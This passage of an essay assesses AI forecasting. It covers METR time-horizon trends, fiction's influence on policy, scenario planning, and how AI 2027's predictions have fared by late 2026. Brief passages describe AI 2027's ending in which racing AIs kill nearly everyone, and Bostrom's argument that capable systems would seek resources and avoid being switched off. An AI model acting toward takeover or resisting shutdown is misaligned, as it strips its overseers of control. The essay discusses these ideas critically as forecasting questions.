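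The novelist Ramez Naam thinks the *AI 2027* scenario is far too fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work with AI. At 80 percent reliability, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long.

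Both claims can be true, because research can speed up a great deal even if models often fail at messy everyday jobs. Neither is easy to check. Critics have told Naam that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies he studied. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

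The time horizon has become harder to measure as it has grown. In January 2026, METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. An early version of Claude Mythos reportedly reached at least 16 hours, about the most the tests could measure. The horizon's growth rate is better established than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

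Even if the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a steady pace, its ability may not be improving steadily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may have come from passing through this range, where longer tasks were barely harder.

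METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential growth continues on some tasks, but that models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

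Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation has the same mathematical form as Stine's speed curve. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into 27 months. Stine had no idea what would drive his curve, but Cotra can point to a cause, because AI systems already do a growing share of the research that improves them. The dispute is over how long they can keep speeding up that research before something else holds them back, such as limited computing power or the judgment that models still lack.

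### What no curve contains

Trend forecasting is poor at predicting sudden political change. Soviet growth figures pointed to decline but not to a collapse in 1991. Tetlock's example is the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010. Its causes had existed for years, and a forecaster could reasonably have called the region unstable at any point in that time. A street vendor triggered the uprisings when he set himself on fire after an official took his goods, an act that no forecaster could have extrapolated from a series of measurements.

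Forecasters also need past data to extrapolate a trend, and a new kind of thing has none. Nobody in 2010 could have extrapolated the time horizon of AI models, because no AI system could attempt most of the tasks used to measure it. The speed curve had the same weakness. A forecaster in 1900 might have guessed from train records that people would one day travel at 500 miles per hour, but not that they would fly or that cities would need airports.

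Effects on daily life are even harder to predict. In 1998 Patrick Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but people bought mobile phones instead, and many later gave up their only landline. Forecasters can use price trends to estimate what people will be able to afford, but they need another kind of reasoning to predict what people will want.

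### When to trust a trend

Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests a rough rule for how far ahead a trend is useful. When a forecaster looks as far ahead as the record goes back (*τ* equals *m*), not knowing the true trend adds as much to the expected squared error as all the future surprises do. At three times that distance, it adds three times as much as the surprises. So a trend from ten years of data may be useful for the next five, but most of the error in a thirty-year forecast comes from not knowing the trend.

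That rule assumes that the causes of the trend will continue, which the data alone cannot show. The solar forecast was reasonable partly because people understood why modules were getting cheaper. Factories were growing, and manufacturers were wasting less silicon. No physical limit was close, and the same method had already worked on dozens of other products. Stine's speed curve covered thousands of years, but it depended on a new invention every few decades and predicted speeds faster than light.

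METR's trend falls between the two. It has held up in several reanalyses, and more computing power and better training explain it at least in part. But the fast pace is only about two years old, and METR's measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. A forecaster could reasonably use the trend to estimate what models will do on similar software tasks next summer, with a range of at least a factor of two either way. Using it to date the arrival of superintelligence means extending it to kinds of work it doesn't cover.

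## What stories can contribute, and whether sounding like fiction counts against a forecast

Trend forecasters extend what people have already measured, so their method can't suggest a new kind of thing, but fiction can. Some of fiction's defenders also say that stories help bring about the futures they depict, and that people cope better with a crisis they have already imagined. Critics, however, often distrust a forecast because it resembles a story, and they frequently raise this objection to warnings about AI.

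### The issue of *Astounding* that came true

In November 1948, *Astounding* printed a letter from Richard Hoen, a reader in Buffalo, New York, who praised the stories in the November 1949 issue, which did not yet exist. Hoen had made up six titles, assigned them to well-known writers and ranked them. John W. Campbell replied in print that Hoen "must be off on another time track".

Campbell then decided to produce the issue. As Silverberg tells it, he explained the joke to five of the writers, including Robert Heinlein and A. E. van Vogt, and gave them their titles, and all five delivered their stories. Hubert Rogers did the cover, as in Hoen's letter. Campbell's claim that a desirable, attainable idea could force itself into reality comes from this issue's editorial, and his next line revealed the joke: "Like, for example, this very issue". Hoen had forgotten his letter, and a friend had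 to point out the coincidence.

The letter would score extremely well as a forecast, because Hoen named six stories a year ahead and five of them appeared. The sixth, his favourite, was supposed to be by Don A. Stuart, a pen name of Campbell's, but Campbell had given up writing fiction. Yet Hoen had no foresight. He was right about the things Campbell could arrange, but less accurate about what readers would think. He had ranked Theodore Sturgeon's story below those of van Vogt and Lester del Rey, but the magazine's readers voted it above both, and Hoen agreed with them after reading the real stories.

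Anyone who credits a writer with foresight should ask whether somebody read the prediction and had the power to make it come true, as Campbell did within a year with the help of five writers.

### War rooms and rockets

The best-known claim about fiction's influence on the US Navy also comes from Campbell. In E. E. Smith's *Gray Lensman*, which *Astounding* began to serialize in October 1939, commanders direct an enormous fleet from the *Directrix*, a ship where a huge tank displays the position of every vessel. During the Second World War the navy gave its warships Combat Information Centers, rooms where sailors combined reports from radar, radio and lookouts. In June 1947 Campbell wrote to Smith that a naval officer, Cal Laning, had told him the navy had taken the arrangement directly and deliberately from the *Directrix*.

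Laning had worked on these centres and was an old friend of Heinlein, so the story is believable. But it is one officer's remark, and the editor who passed it on believed that fiction shaped reality and was writing to the author it flattered. The Royal Air Force was already plotting aircraft on large map tables during the Battle of Britain in 1940, and any navy with radar needed a place to combine the reports. Smith may have influenced the layout of the rooms or made officers quicker to accept them, but the navy would probably have built something similar without him.

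The evidence is better for spaceflight. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who worked out much of the theory of rocket travel, wrote that Jules Verne probably sowed "the first seeds of the idea". Slaughter (2024), in *The Wrath of Khong*, quotes the historian Walter McDougall, who says the other great rocket pioneers had all read Verne, H. G. Wells and their imitators. Having read Verne is weak evidence of influence on its own, because millions of people read him and never built a rocket. Tsiolkovsky's own account is stronger evidence. His case also shows that a story can influence a technology without predicting how it will work. He took the destination from Verne but not the method, a cannon that would have crushed the travellers it fired at the Moon.

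Slaughter, a US Air Force officer, studied how science fiction from the pulp magazines affected early American military policy on space. She looked at the themes of space as a frontier, nuclear apocalypse and human spaceflight. Her method comes from the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, who studied how leaders use comparisons with past events when deciding whether to fight. A comparison can help them define the situation, choose a policy, judge whether it is right, see the dangers of the alternatives, weigh what is at stake and estimate the chance of success.

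Slaughter concludes that the stories helped policymakers with the first three of these tasks, and in two of the cases also warned them about other options. The stories did not help them weigh the stakes or predict whether a policy would succeed. Forecasts are meant to make that kind of prediction, so the study offers no evidence that fiction helped anyone forecast, even though it finds that fiction was influential.

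It is also hard to show that policy would have been different without the stories. At a symposium on space travel in 1954, R. C. Truax of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics said there was "no overwhelming rational reason" to build a space station or send a rocket to the Moon. He told advocates that they would have to "fire the imaginations" of the public, which Arthur C. Clarke, the main speaker, was already trying to do. Fiction had made spaceflight a familiar idea by the time Sputnik was launched three years later, but American politicians funded it to compete with the Soviet Union.

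Fiction's influence may be greater when one rich reader can act alone. Jeff Bezos, who grew up reading Heinlein and Isaac Asimov, founded the rocket company Blue Origin, and in 2018 he personally stepped in to save *The Expanse*, a television series about a colonized solar system. Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX, says that Asimov's Foundation stories influenced him. Their companies' spending and rockets are a good reason to think a settlement on the Moon or Mars somewhat more likely. A forecaster who has already counted these has no reason to raise the estimate further because the founders read science fiction.

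A story can also affect events even if nobody builds what it depicts. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a scenario set in June 2028. Gizmodo's *An AI Thought Experiment on Substack Is Sending The Stock Market Spiraling* describes the scenario, in which AI agents have replaced so many office workers that American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent. Share prices fell that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first AI sell-off "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

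If so, the story affected the market in 2026, but that isn't evidence about unemployment in 2028. Investors who don't believe a scenario may still sell because they expect it to frighten other investors.

### Rehearsing for a crisis

Governments use invented futures in war games, disaster exercises and commissioned stories. Their interest in these grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which a government inquiry blamed partly on a "failure of imagination". *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper on AI and national security, examines this practice.

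Security planners traditionally list what might happen, estimate each event's probability and damage, and decide what to do about it. Montgomery and Nelson describe two ways this goes wrong. Planners may round a small probability down to zero, as American agencies did when warned that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. They may also fail to list an event. In the alternative, which the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking, planners set probability aside and ask what would follow if the event happened.

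In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, participants playing senior officials had to respond to a biological attack on the United States. They had few policies to choose from, hospitals had no room for a surge of patients, and state and federal authorities clashed. These lessons were useful however unlikely a smallpox attack was, because many other epidemics would expose the same weaknesses. The exercise's death toll was much less informative, because it depended on the designers' assumption that each patient would infect ten others, which some epidemiologists thought far too high.

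Setting probability aside is a problem when somebody has to decide which scenarios deserve money and attention. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90 percent of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the government to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely. Montgomery and Nelson also blame this kind of thinking for the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated a 1 percent chance of a threat as a certainty, with tragic results in Iraq.

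In *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. After imagining an outcome in detail, they thought it more likely, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this because they could see how almost anything might happen.

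Tetlock tested the experts' probabilities, not how well they would have handled a surprise. An exercise could easily make officials worse at judging how likely an attack is and better at responding to one. It therefore makes sense to use scenarios to find weaknesses, and to get the probabilities from people who haven't just taken part in an exercise.

Montgomery and Nelson want governments to keep using fiction, but to use several scenarios, consult experts and state openly which ideas came from stories. They also want scenario writers to change as little about the world as possible and to avoid "heroic assumptions" about technology, such as machine-learning methods that don't yet exist or a singularity that arrives soon. These last two recommendations are less convincing. Applied strictly in 2020, they would probably have ruled out a scenario in which AI systems proved major theorems by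 2026. Keeping stories close to the present also removes their main advantage over trend lines.

### Robinson's defence

The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, best known for a trilogy about settling Mars, defends science fiction without claiming that it predicts well. In Scientific American, he compares it to how people plan their lives. They imagine several courses of action, consider how each would feel and work out what it would require of them now, and he sees science fiction as doing the same for a whole society. Robinson says readers need more than one story because the present could lead to anything from mass extinction to a stable utopia, and they need to see that range.

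Robinson thinks everyone who predicts the future is guessing and that novelists are the honest ones. He says a futurist charges a business $10,000 to say what will happen, while a novelist charges $10 to say what could happen. He is sceptical of trend lines because most growth levels off. When deer colonise an island, their population rises slowly, then fast, then flattens as food runs out. He expects Moore's law, the regular shrinking of computer chips, to look like the steep middle of such a curve.

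He does allow two methods. One is to look for a trend with so much momentum that it will shape everything else, as Asimov did in 1964 with population growth and as Robinson does with climate change. The other is to rule out whatever can't happen. He now rules out human travel to the stars because of cosmic radiation and the difficulty of keeping people healthy in sealed ships for generations.

Robinson's defence is persuasive as long as readers see a range. Mid-century readers mostly didn't, since hundreds of stories shared a handful of settings. His second method depends on knowing what is impossible, and he applies it rather freely to AI. He says the idea of a singularity ignores "many realities of the brain, computers, will, agency and history", but doesn't say what these are. He then suggests reading warnings about AI as a metaphor for the fear that science has slipped out of human control.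 Some of the people giving the warnings may well feel that fear, but they also mean the warnings literally, and reading a claim as a metaphor doesn't show whether it is true.

### "That sounds like science fiction"

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba makes a more hostile case against speculation about advanced AI. He argues that generations of computer scientists took their ideas from Asimov, Clarke, William Gibson and others, and that fiction can limit their thinking by "sweetening" some concepts, valid or not, at the expense of alternatives. He thinks fictional AI may supply useful metaphors but not foresight, because writers tailor it to popular entertainment. Grba finds the same tropes in research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and says this research helps the AI industry by making its products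 seem momentous.

Grba is right that fictional AI is poor evidence about real AI. But someone can get an idea from a novel and then find good reasons for it, as Tsiolkovsky did. The researchers Grba criticizes have also thought about the problem. He singles out Nick Bostrom's 2002 essay *Existential Risks* as an early work in the field, and in that essay Bostrom named good-story bias and advised readers to correct for it.

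Some of Grba's other objections have nothing to do with fiction. He says nobody knows whether computers can reproduce human intelligence, and that Bostrom doesn't explain how a superintelligence would come about. He also sees no reason why software built for one goal would adopt domination as its ultimate goal. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off as a means of achieving that goal, not that domination would become its ultimate goal. Experiments with AI systems can test whether they behave this way, and any resemblance to the plot of *The Terminator* doesn't affect the results.

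A subtler objection is that the predictions everyone has heard of are likely to be too dramatic and too early, because people prefer to discuss futures that are exciting and due in their own lifetimes. For example, the film *Contagion* (2011), whose makers consulted epidemiologists, correctly showed a new virus spreading from a bat to people and then around the world. But the film's virus kills at least a quarter of those it infects, while Covid-19 killed around 1 percent or fewer. This is a reason to doubt the most dramatic version of a danger, but dismissing pandemics altogether in 2011 because they appeared in films would have been a much worse mistake than overestimating how deadly one would be.

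AI fits this pattern only partly. A rebellious machine gives a writer a villain, which is one reason fiction has so many of them. But in the version that worries many researchers most, the machine is so much more capable than people that it wins quickly and for good. Like Bostrom's sudden extinction, this would be dull to watch, and films usually replace it with a long war that the humans can win.

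Sounding like science fiction counts against a forecast only if wrong forecasts sound that way more often than correct ones. Suppose that 80 percent of wrong forecasts about radical new technology sound like science fiction when people first hear them, and that 70 percent of correct ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 70 divided by 80, or about 0.9, and a reader who gave a forecast a 10 percent chance should lower it to about 9 percent. If the figures were reversed, the reader should raise it to about 11 percent. Nobody has measured the real figures, but the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the pocket telephone all once sounded like science fiction, and so did G. Harry Stine's mistaken forecast of near-infinite speeds.

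Most radical predictions fail, so a forecaster should start from a low base rate. Such predictions also tend to sound far-fetched, but the base rate already accounts for that, so lowering a forecast's probability again because it resembles a film would count the same thing twice.

### A forecast written as a story

These questions are hardest to separate in *AI 2027*, the scenario from April 2025 whose assumed pace of AI progress looked too fast that summer. It has characters of a sort, including OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each AI model to help build the next. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of the models, and by the end of that year AI is better than people at everything. The story then has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone, and another in which people slow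 down and stay in control.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say their goal in *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy". They based the scenario on trend data, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, volunteered to rewrite it in a more engaging style, and the team credits him with "the fun parts of the story". Readers therefore have reason to suspect good-story bias in the telling, even if the forecasts had none.

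Writing out a whole sequence of events forced the team to notice questions they had overlooked, such as what a government would do when it learned of a theft. It also let other people check the team's predictions, because a claim about OpenBrain's revenue in a particular year is specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike "AI will transform society." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the scenario with events, estimates how fast reality is moving relative to the story, and adjusts his later dates to match.

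By the conjunction rule, the detail also makes the story as a whole very improbable. If there is an even chance that China steals a leading model during 2027, and every month is equally likely, the chance that it happens in February is only about 4 percent. The scenario's two endings can't both happen, and many others are possible. Its introduction describes it as "one of many possible futures", but readers can easily forget that when a story is vivid.

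Even the title of AI 2027 misled people. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for human-level AI, and that their medians were later. A forecaster might, for example, give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think there was a 75 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive later. Eli Lifland, another member of the team, had a median of 2030 for AI that could outperform the best human programmers, a stage the story reaches in early 2027.

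### How its dates look in late 2026

The team graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and those for the first half of 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The share price figure comes from ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

| Claim in the scenario | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
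| Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Mid-2025 | Correct, in the team's view |
| The leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| The leading company's annualized revenue is $18 billion | Late 2025 | OpenAI's was about $20 billion |
| AI takes over much of the coding at the leading company | Early 2026 | "Very on-point", in the team's view |
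| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months behind on one index |
| China starts to nationalize its AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| The American stock market rises 30 percent | During 2026 | The S&P 500 was up 4.9 percent on 25 November |

The claims about technology and revenue have been more accurate than those about governments and investors, much as Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein predicted technology better than its social effects. The team had relied heavily on straight trend lines for 2025 and 2026, which did not help it predict the Chinese leadership's decisions. It considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error, because the survey it used to measure attention had shown no increase. In the story, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. Activists did hold a nationwide protest that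 October, with a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75 percent, and by August 2026 the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. These figures depend on how one combines the predictions. The first estimate of 65 percent came from averaging categories, whereas a simple average of individual predictions gave 75 percent from the same data. On the blog Second Thoughts, a critic objected that benchmark scores and data centres counted for too much in the result, while the estimate of how much AI was speeding up research had come out far lower. A member of the team replied that the research figure was low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point.

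Outsiders have checked the scenario too. The *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each claim a status such as "Confirmed" or "Behind" and lists the evidence for and against it. Its maintainer has no connection with the team but uses the team's grades as one reference point, so the two assessments are not fully independent. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, had expected everything to take longer and found the story "farfetched". A year later, it thought many of the specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

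The team then changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was advancing to calculate that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. This would put reality five months ahead of the story on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. The team now thinks an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

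A result with a 4 percent chance should make a forecaster doubt the model, the measurement or both. METR gave a wide range, and outsiders can't see much of its evidence. The team's dates also moved later during 2025, earlier in the first months of 2026 and earlier again in November. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but swings this large suggest that readers should allow for a wider range of dates than the team gives at any one time.

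The new forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although Lifland and colleagues are urging companies to do so. This condition avoids a problem with novels about nuclear war, which would count as failed predictions if their warnings succeeded. But if governments or companies do slow down, nobody will be able to score the forecasts.

People who disagree with the team no longer necessarily treat the scenario as fantasy. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots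 that fold laundry about as fast as a person.
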